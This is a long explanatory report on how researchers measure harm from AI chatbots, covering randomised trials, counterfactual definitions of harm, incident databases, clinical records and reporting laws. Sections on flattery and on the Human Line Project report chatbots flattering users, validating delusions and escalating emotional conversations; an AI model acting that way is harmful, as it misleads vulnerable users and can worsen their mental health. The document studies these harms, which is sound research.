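On the same day in October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media published its own test of the safety alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that testers received no alerts after explicitly discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably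 finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how many teenagers' conversations its system flags, how many of those lead to an alert, and how long the alerts take.

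## What can experiments on people show?

A system harms someone if their outcome with it is worse than it would have been without it. Logs can record only the outcome with the system. Researchers call the other outcome the counterfactual. If a man asks a chatbot about a mole and then waits three months to see a doctor, no one can observe what would have happened over those months without the chatbot.

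In a randomised experiment, researchers use a lottery to decide who gets the chatbot. The people who get it and the people who don't should then be alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure. A later difference between the two groups comes from the chatbot or from chance, and statisticians can work out how big a difference chance is likely to produce.

### Worse off than what?

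The result still depends on what the other group does. Suppose the man would have ignored his mole for a year without an AI to ask. Compared with that, the chatbot helped him. But if he would otherwise have used a search engine and found a page telling him to see a doctor within two weeks, the chatbot harmed him. A pharmacist might have given him better advice than either. The most useful comparison depends on the decision to be made. A regulator considering banning a product needs to know what its users would turn to instead, while a developer choosing between two versions can compare them with each other.

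Whether an AI does better than a human can depend on which one people wanted to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a stranger. The researchers then assigned them to one of the two, mostly at random, for a five-minute text chat. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, the AI did clearly better than the stranger only with those who had wanted an AI. A judge model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference probably lay in how people received them. A friend or a therapist might have done better than the stranger.

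Computer scientists have tried to make the definition exact. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson compare an action with a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. They take what actually happened to a person, estimate what would have happened to the same person under the default, and count any shortfall:

harm = value of the outcome under the default − value of the actual outcome, or zero if that is negative

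If the alternative is uncertain, this measure of harm averages over the possibilities. It counts benefits separately, so one patient's recovery doesn't cancel another's death. Two treatments with the same recovery rate can therefore differ in harm if one sometimes kills patients who would have recovered without it.

One objection is that the formula misses harm that a backup cause would have produced anyway. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman with chest pain not to call an ambulance, and her brother would have persuaded her if the chatbot hadn't. She would have stayed at home either way, so the formula gives zero, even though the chatbot's advice kept her there.

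Beckers, Chockler and Halpern deal with such cases in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). In their account, roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below a default level of well-being when an alternative could have led to a better one. Their test of causation can hold fixed the fact that the brother said nothing. Given his silence, the woman would have called an ambulance without the chatbot, so the chatbot harmed her. The weakness of this account is that somebody has to choose the default level. A chatbot's mediocre advice to a depressed person may count as harm if the default is weekly therapy, but may not if the default is whatever they could manage alone.

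Trials generally use the simpler comparison, between a system and a stated alternative, but they can't make even that comparison for an individual person.

### What an average hides

Suppose a trial finds that 12% of people fare badly with a system and 10% fare badly without it. The average effect is 2 percentage points, and it is tempting to conclude that the system harms 2% of people. That is only the lowest possible figure. The trial shows how many people fared badly in each group, but not whether they are the same sort of people, and the results fit both of these extremes:

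| What would happen to a person | Fewest people harmed | Most people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Fares badly either way | 10% | 0% |
| Fares badly only with the system (harmed) | 2% | 12% |
| Fares badly only without it (helped) | 0% | 10% |
| Fares well either way | 88% | 78% |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to 12% and the first and third add up to 10%. The share harmed could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. A bigger trial would not narrow this range, because it would only measure the same two percentages more precisely. Even if the average effect were zero, 10% of people could be harmed and 10% helped.

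Information about the participants can narrow the range of possible shares harmed. For example, half of the participants might have been lonely at the start. If 20% of the lonely half fare badly with the system and 10% without it, while the figures for the other half are 4% and 10%, the overall rates are still 12% and 10%. But now the system must have harmed at least 10% of the lonely half, which is 5% of everyone.

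Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents as a reason to expect such differences. Social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Li and colleagues also warn that badly designed subgroup analysis produces unreliable findings. A researcher who checks twenty subgroups will probably find an "effect" in at least one by chance, so it is safer to name the subgroups before collecting the data.

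### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best-known experiment on chatbots and well-being is a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), non-personal conversations (such as learning to budget) or conversations about anything they liked. This made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

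The researchers measured four outcomes by questionnaire:

- loneliness, from 1 to 4
- social contact with other people, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5
- problematic use of the chatbot, from 1 to 5

In the newest version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

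The first version, from March 2025, could have led readers to a different conclusion, that voice protects people. As Phang and colleagues summarised it, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, once the researchers controlled for how long each person had used the chatbot. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

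Controlling for usage time can mislead when the experimental condition itself affects usage. Suppose two groups of 100 people each include 20 lonely people, and neither version of the chatbot changes anyone's loneliness. The text version is dull, so only the 20 lonely people use it heavily. The engaging voice is fun, so the 20 lonely people and 60 others use it heavily. If a researcher compares only the heavy users, all of those in the text group are lonely but only a quarter of those in the voice group are, so the voice falsely appears to reduce loneliness.

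Adjustment can also hide a real harm. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking for two hours a night, comparing people who talked for the same length of time removes the effect the trial was meant to find. The condition may have affected usage here, since Phang and colleagues found that the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. Adjusting for something measured before the trial, such as loneliness on the first day, doesn't cause this problem, because the chatbot can't have changed it.

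The finding about heavy use has a different weakness, because participants weren't randomly assigned how much to use the chatbot. Their well-being at the start was related both to their usage and to their well-being at the end, so the finding may simply reflect unhappy people talking to it more. Li and colleagues describe a theory from media research called reinforcing spirals, in which people choose what to watch partly based on who they are, and what they watch then affects their next choice. Loneliness and heavy chatbot use could increase each other in the same way. A trial could test heavy use directly by randomly asking some people to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

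### What the missing group costs

Every participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT, under one of nine conditions. On average, they were less lonely after four weeks than at the start, and they also socialised less. ChatGPT could have caused either change, but so could the season or the habit of answering questions about one's feelings. The researchers could have subtracted these other influences if they had asked a tenth group to write in a diary for five minutes a day instead of using ChatGPT. Without such a group, the finding of no significant effects applies only to differences between kinds of ChatGPT use. All nine conditions might have helped or harmed people by about the same amount.

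*Tailored to you*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, has the same limitation. They gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier sessions, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, and a third had neither. Several changes over the five days came mostly with repeated use and had little to do with personalisation. But because everyone talked to a chatbot and filled in questionnaires every day, the trial can't fully separate the effects of the chatbot from those of the questionnaires.

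Dropout adds to the uncertainty. The OpenAI and MIT team recruited 2,539 people and analysed 981, or 39%. Shi and colleagues, who used data from the same trial, report that the team excluded 644 people for missing daily tasks and 101 for using the chatbot too little. Someone who found the daily chats upsetting might well have skipped them and so been left out of the analysis. If people drop out of different conditions for different reasons, the randomly assigned groups may also no longer be comparable.

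The team also didn't measure dependence and problematic use until the end of the first week. If the chatbot had made people dependent within days, the baseline scores would already have included that increase.

The trial may also have been too small. Pooling the conditions gives about 327 people for each mode, which gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary). Taking each person's starting score into account raises that chance somewhat, but the trial could still easily have missed the smaller effects that other researchers have since reported.

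The experiment did affect who people said they would talk to about personal issues. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both. Shi and colleagues found that among people assigned to personal conversations, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those assigned to non-personal conversations, the share choosing AI fell slightly, from 20.2% to 19.0%. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is fairly good evidence that talking to ChatGPT about personal matters makes people more willing to do it again. It isn't evidence of harm, because the researchers didn't check whether these people later talked less to their friends or were worse off if they did.

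### Companions and personal advice

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers gave people different levels of friendliness by turning up or down a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. The model joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own when the vector was turned up, and was cold and formal when it was turned down.

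The warmer versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment lasted longer. People who used the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. After a month, though, Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on emotional or social health. Attachment was strongest for moderately warm models, and the warmest ones put people off.

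They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their feelings or UK politics. Those who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This could mean that emotional conversations hurt people or that political ones helped them. The researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. The political group did a little better than these people, and the emotional group did about the same. That suggests a missed benefit more than a direct harm, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to talk once or for a month.

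Some participants liked the chatbot less as the month went on but felt sadder about leaving it. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependency and calculate a number needed to harm, which is how many people must use a system for one more person to be affected. The number was 23 for the warm versions compared with the cold ones, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points (1 ÷ 23). Like the 2 points in the earlier example, this is a net figure. Warmth could have caused the pattern in more than 4.3% of people if it also prevented it in others. The pattern is still a proxy for harm, since warmth had no measurable effect on the health scales.

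The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied whether people follow a chatbot's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the advice group and 60% of the hobby group said they had followed the chatbot's advice. More than 60% reported following it even when the stakes were high.

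Luettgau and colleagues found that people who discussed their problems felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed hobbies, but found no difference at the follow-up. People who had followed the advice reported better well-being than those who hadn't, but so did people who had followed advice about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something tend both to take advice and to feel better. Personalising the chatbot with information about people's circumstances slightly improved their well-being at the follow-up.

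As well as averages, the trial reported how many people got meaningfully worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety, which was around 6% to 8% in every condition. This doesn't show that AI advice harmed that share of users, because the rate was about the same in the hobby group. Equal rates would result if the chatbot harmed nobody, but also if it harmed several per cent of people and helped just as many.

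Few trials compare using a chatbot with not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) made this comparison by randomly assigning 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games daily for 21 days. It found no significant overall effect on social health. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only fairly large effects, of around 0.4 standard deviations or more.

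### Flattery

Flattery is one of the most common proxies for harm in AI evaluation, so it matters whether it makes people worse off. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this question with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and rated its answers more highly.

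These are intentions, measured minutes after a single conversation, and nobody followed up to see whether the participants apologised. In the other experiment, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the online consensus that they were in the wrong. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, and we can't tell from the study how much comes from flattery making them less so.

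Lujain Ibrahim, who led the 2024 proposal for testing how chatbots affect people over time, has since led a longer study that tries to separate the two. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,400 US adults for three weeks. Participants given an AI had twelve conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of the same model. The researchers picked topics on which flattery could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

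By the end, people who had used the flattering version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives than people who had used the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). But they spent just as much time with other people, felt just as understood by them, and showed no loss of intellectual humility. Their mood didn't differ either. The team had labelled social satisfaction an exploratory measure in advance, so another team should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

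In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with a flattering AI than after one with a neutral AI. This doesn't contradict the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions, but it suggests that flattery looks worse when compared with criticism than with neutrality. The three-week study included a group with no AI, but that group answered only the first and last surveys, so it can't be compared on anything the researchers measured weekly.

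### Learning and decisions

The clearest evidence of harm compared with no AI comes from experiments on learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary version did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on the exam that followed. Students with the version that gave hints did 127% better on the practice problems than those without AI, and about as well on the exam.

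Judged by practice scores alone, both chatbots would have ranked above the books. The exam showed that one of them had left students worse off, at least on that material and over that period. The other chatbot, a tutoring version, avoided most of the harm but didn't improve exam results either.

Other researchers have found gains. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues describe a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class on the same material, and they usually took less time. The trial compared the tutor with good teaching, which is a harder test than comparing it with books alone. But these were motivated university students, and the trial covered only two lessons.

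AI can also improve decisions, which an evaluator who looks only for harm would miss. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 adults in the UK and the US faced four scenarios designed to trigger common errors, such as sticking with a bad plan because of the money already spent on it. One group had no AI, one could click for AI advice, one saw advice automatically, and one saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI reduced some errors, depending on its design and the kind of error.

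### What trials cannot reach

In the well-being trials above, people used a chatbot for about a month at most. Losing friends or confidence could take years, and the attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured could fade or deepen in that time. Longer trials are possible, but more people usually drop out, and researchers can't easily keep a comparison group from using AI for two years when it is built into search engines and phones.

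The well-being trials also recruited adults. Schools can let researchers test maths tutors on teenagers, but an ethics board is unlikely to approve a trial that gives teenagers a companion chatbot to see whether they become dependent on it. For similar reasons, researchers remove dangers before a trial starts. In a pilot for *Tailored to you*, the model escalated the emotional content of some conversations, so the researchers changed its instructions in every condition. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter that replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. These were the right decisions, but they mean the results describe a safer product than the one the public uses.

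Models also change faster than researchers can publish trials. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, ran their 2026 experiments on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Trial results stay useful for longer if they test a trait instead of a product. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28 on a scale where attachment peaked at 0.5. If warmth affects people in the same way in newer models, a developer can use the trial's results to judge a model built after the trial.

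Rare and severe harms are the hardest to detect in trials. When nobody in a trial suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 divided by the number of people. For 2,302 people, the limit is 0.13%. A rate at that limit would still mean more than a million cases among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot had raised the rate of a severe harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group.

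Only the companies have that many users, and they could withhold a feature from a random share of them. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. That is a reasonable condition, but someone having a psychotic episode is unlikely to sign up. Even a very large trial could therefore miss many of the people most at risk. Most of what is known about these people comes from reports of individual cases.

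## What can reports from people who were harmed show?

Serious harm rarely happens during a trial, but some of the people harmed, or their families, later tell a journalist, a support group or a doctor. An incident report records one such case. These reports can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to test for, but they are much less useful for estimating how common it is.

### How a case gets into a database

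Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, the collection that CSET's staff annotated before they wrote their framework. The AI Incident Database invites people to do so even when they aren't sure that an event qualifies. Its editors then ask five questions, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*:

- Did a specific event happen?
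- Can the editors identify an AI system?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Did the event harm someone or something, or nearly do so?
- Does at least one source support the account?

For the third question, editors use much the same test as CSET, asking whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A case qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Editors normally leave out service outages and failed benchmark tests. A false or offensive chatbot reply isn't enough either, unless it had a consequence such as psychological injury to the user.

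The editors group all the articles and court filings about one event under a single number. They record who built the system, who used it, which product it was and whom it allegedly harmed. They don't investigate whether each allegation is true, which is why many of their titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1,618. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents that editors had added since the start of May. The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, while 11 concerned chatbots and problems such as self-harm, delusions or violence. At least 15 incidents, about a tenth of the total added, came from Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local news. Kosovo's share of the added incidents therefore can't be used to estimate its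 share of AI incidents worldwide.

The OECD's collection is about twelve times as large, mainly because software compiles it. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 18,100 two months earlier. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

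The results include many stories in which nobody was hurt. Entries listed as hazards include a speech about AI risks by the head of MI6 and a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency company Binance set up to protect encryption. Two entries from the same day describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The total is therefore a count of news events that software judged to involve AI harm or risk, not a count of victims.

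### An analysis of 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) uses incident records to examine how AI that produces text, images, audio or video harms people, and which people it harms. The team combined the AI Incident Database with a similar collection called AIAAIC and picked out 499 relevant incidents by hand. They left out the OECD's monitor because it selects incidents automatically. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two kinds of victim, and every failure that contributed.

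In 301 of the incidents (60%), at least one failure was in how someone used the system. Of these, 198 involved malicious use, often with deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). In another 80, someone used AI where others expected human work, such as students who cheated. The other 23 involved careless use, such as lawyers who filed court papers without checking that the cases they cited existed. Failures in developing or testing the system contributed to 118 incidents, and failures in its design, including how companies collected data, contributed to 112.

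Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the system. Those harmed included women who found their faces in fake pornography and companies that lost money to an imitation of their chief executive. When users were harmed, the most common failure was a model presenting false information as fact. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mostly address harm to users, and that protecting everyone else also requires studying how people use the model.

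The two main findings overlap, because when a scammer clones a voice, the scammer is the user and the victim is someone else. The findings differ from those of an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most incidents harmed the user and most involved no malice. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the contrast to differences between generative AI and older systems, but the earlier team had language models classify the incidents, so the difference in method may explain some of it.

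Some of the harms in the 499 incidents may never have happened. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed someone had. For example, a chatbot persuaded one user to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded the case as if this had been the wrong decision.

Slow harms, by contrast, are almost absent from the databases. The researchers coded one incident each for addiction, over-reliance and self-harm, and five for emotional distress. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so the student who gradually stops seeing her friends would have no single event to submit. Li and colleagues expect such harms to fall largely on users, so the balance of harm between users and other people could look quite different if databases recorded them.

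### 185 reports from users and their families

A support group can collect accounts that never reach the press. The Human Line Project, based in Montreal, ran an online form from August 2025 to February 2026 for people who believed a chatbot had harmed their mental health or that of someone they knew. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the responses. Removing duplicates and responses with too little detail left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from other people, mostly relatives and partners. Pairs of clinicians coded the accounts, and a third clinician settled any disagreements.

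Delusions appeared in 102 of the 185 reports. Grandiose beliefs (an exaggerated sense of one's own importance or powers) were involved in 58 of these and persecutory beliefs in 35, so grandiose delusions were about 1.7 times as common. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Morrin and colleagues suggest that flattery by chatbots might explain why grandiose beliefs were more common. To test this, researchers would need the ratio of grandiose to persecutory delusions in similar patients who became delusional without using a chatbot.

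The consequences people described were often serious. Isolation appeared in 105 reports, relationship breakdown in 61, hospital admission in 39 and job loss in 31. Four reports described a death by suicide.

Two of the study's other findings are less certain than they seem. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, but this is based on only 64 reports. Companionship was the most common reason for use, with 37 reports, but creativity or leisure had 36. The form for relatives and friends had no question about why the person had used the chatbot. Among the first-hand accounts, creativity or leisure was the most common reason, with 32 reports compared with 30 for companionship.

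The two groups also differed in how often they reported isolation, which appeared in 84% of the second-hand reports and 31% of the first-hand ones. People in the middle of a delusion may not notice how far they have withdrawn, or relatives may report only the worst cases. The form for relatives also included a direct question about isolation, which probably prompted some of them to mention it.

In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. ChatGPT also began to remember more from earlier conversations that month. Either change could have contributed, but the number of users was also growing, and a form that opened in August was likely to attract people with recent troubles.

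Morrin and colleagues call their findings an early signal and say they can't show cause or prevalence. The team could not check diagnoses and did not set hypotheses in advance, and everyone who filled in the form had chosen to report harm. Nobody asked every contributor the same full set of questions, so a report that doesn't mention a suicide attempt isn't evidence that none occurred. The count of delusions is also uncertain, because the clinicians agreed only moderately on which accounts described them (a kappa of 0.52).

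### The missing denominator

If all 185 reports describe real harm, the total number of such cases would be 1,850 if one in ten reached the Human Line Project, and 18,500 if one in a hundred did. Nobody knows the true fraction, or whether it lies between these two.

A rate also needs a number of users. ChatGPT accounted for 126 of the reports and has about 900 million weekly users:

| Share of cases reported | Implied ChatGPT cases | Implied rate |
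|---|---|---|
| All | 126 | 1 in 7.1 million users |
| 1 in 10 | 1,260 | 1 in 710,000 users |
| 1 in 100 | 12,600 | 1 in 71,000 users |

These rates are only illustrations. The reports cover a long period, while the user count covers one week. Most of those users may also never have the long, personal conversations that appear in the reports. A better denominator would be the number of people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, which only the companies could provide.

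The true number could also be lower than the reports suggest, because some of these people would have become ill anyway. If one case in ten was reported, but four-fifths of all cases would have occurred without the chatbot, then the chatbot harmed 370 people, not 1,850. A count of reports is therefore not a reliable minimum for the number of people harmed.

For the same reason, researchers can't use reports to rank companies. Claude appears in 7 of the 185 reports and Character.AI in 15, but these counts don't show how the dangers of the two systems compare. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use incident counts to compare safety unless they know how many people used each system and which cases are likely to be missing.

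### How the press shapes the record

Most incident databases rely heavily on news reports. Atherton and McGregor expect them to overrepresent rich countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language stories. Harm inside a private organisation, or in the routine work of a government office, is less likely to appear.

Which harm seems most common also depends on who collects the reports. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press stories, found suicidal thoughts and behaviour most often. In the 185 reports to the Human Line Project, delusions appeared in 102 and suicidal thoughts in 11. Deaths are more newsworthy than delusions, and the evidence that a chatbot played a part often comes from a grieving family or a journalist.

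News coverage can also change the number of reports without any change in harm. A woman whose husband became delusional in 2024 may not connect his illness with ChatGPT until she reads about a similar case in 2026. For this reason, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts stories into 14 themes, presents the rises and falls as changes in media attention.

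John Torous, a psychiatrist, told the Harvard Gazette that what doctors see in emergency departments and clinics "seems very different" from the picture in the press. The Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes how Torous and two colleagues divided the cases by the part AI plays in a patient's delusions. AI can be a catalyst that helps set off the delusions, an amplifier that makes them stronger, a co-author that helps the patient develop them, or the object that they are about.

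### What clinical records add

Medical notes avoid some of these problems, because doctors write them whether or not the patient blames a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study in which Danish psychiatrists searched 53,974 patients' notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that 38 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have harmed their mental health. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 and eating disorders in 5.

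The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to learn about their illness or feel less lonely. A website for reporting harm would have missed them.

Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives about 1 patient in 1,400, but this is not the rate of harm among patients who use chatbots. Many of the patients may never have used one, and staff didn't routinely ask. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, thinks there are many more cases than these. He also says part of the increase over time probably reflects greater awareness among the staff who write the notes.

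The researchers state that their findings are not evidence that chatbots caused the harm. But the OECD's monitor logged the study itself as an incident, in an entry titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). According to the entry's automatically generated explanation, chatbot use "directly led" to worsening mental health and even suicides.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an American study, covers only patients with psychosis. A search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 found 73 whose notes mentioned AI. A count based on keywords alone would have included all of them, but three raters judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", a media label that isn't a formal diagnosis. Another 17 had used AI with no clear effect on their illness. The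 remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had talked to a chatbot.

About 61% of the patients with "AI psychosis" were in their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in the other two groups. The raters classified AI as an amplifier in 64% of these cases, which suggests it more often worsened an existing problem than started one. Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but this is weak evidence against that model because more than half of the study period also came after its release and chatbot use was growing.

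Medical notes can't easily show whether heavy chatbot use or the illness came first, because spending all night with a chatbot may be an early symptom of mania. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The dates in both could show whether a patient's beliefs changed before or after heavy use began.

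Clinics could also supply part of the missing denominator by asking every new patient about chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* describes a study of this kind among people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital. If clinics recorded both use and harm, they could compare patients who use chatbots with those who don't, although the two groups might differ in other respects.

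### Drug safety as a model

Trials miss many rare side effects, so drug regulators have long collected reports of suspected reactions after a drug goes on sale, even though these reports are incomplete. Some parts of a similar reporting system exist for AI.

| Drug monitoring | AI |
|---|---|
| Patients and doctors can report a suspected reaction to a regulator | Anyone can submit a case to a public database, but its editors have no power over companies |
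| Manufacturers must pass on serious reports by a deadline | Some laws require reports, mostly of severe events |
| Reports follow a standard format | Databases use different definitions and categories |
| Sales and prescriptions show roughly how many people took the drug | Companies know how many people use a model and how heavily, but publish little of this |
| A report can identify the drug and the dose | A model can change while its name stays the same |

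The OECD has been developing a way for people to report incidents directly, using a common framework, which would help with the first and third rows. The gap in companies' monitoring may be harder to close. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), chatbot companies "do not carefully surveil or transparently report adverse consequences", though OpenAI's crisis estimates are a partial exception.

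Drug safety researchers have a method that works without a denominator. They compare the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the share for other drugs:

reporting ratio = share of reports mentioning the reaction for this drug ÷ share for other drugs

Suppose 20 of 100 reports about a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 5 of every 100 reports about other drugs. The share is four times as high for the new drug, which is a reason to investigate the drug's effect on the liver. This ratio doesn't show how many patients have liver damage, and a burst of publicity can distort it. But researchers could use the same method to check whether delusions make up an unusually large share of the reports about one chatbot, if they had enough reports in a common format.

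### What companies have to report

Some companies now have a legal duty to report. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that the EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious" incidents to the authorities. The Act's definition covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
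- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Its separate rules for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, generally require companies to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died.

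California's threshold is much higher. Its law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control of the model. It also covers harm from catastrophic risks, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

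A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could meet the EU's reporting threshold but would not normally meet California's. Even in the EU, a company might not report the death if it doesn't accept that its model contributed. American drug makers, by contrast, must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days, whether or not they believe the drug caused it.

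## How is harm measured for people who never chose to use the system?

Chatbot tests, conversation logs and user surveys all miss a patient whose hospital ranks her with a risk score, because she never uses the system herself. She may not know the score exists, so she is unlikely to report an incident. The same is true of many people whom software has turned down for a loan or flagged for fraud. Workers who label training data or review violent posts do know about the system, but testing the model they helped build doesn't show how they are doing. A graduate can't tell whether a company advertised fewer jobs this year because of AI.

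Researchers who study these people mostly rely on records that somebody kept for another purpose, such as blood tests, appeals and payrolls.

### A health score that predicted cost

The best-known study of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

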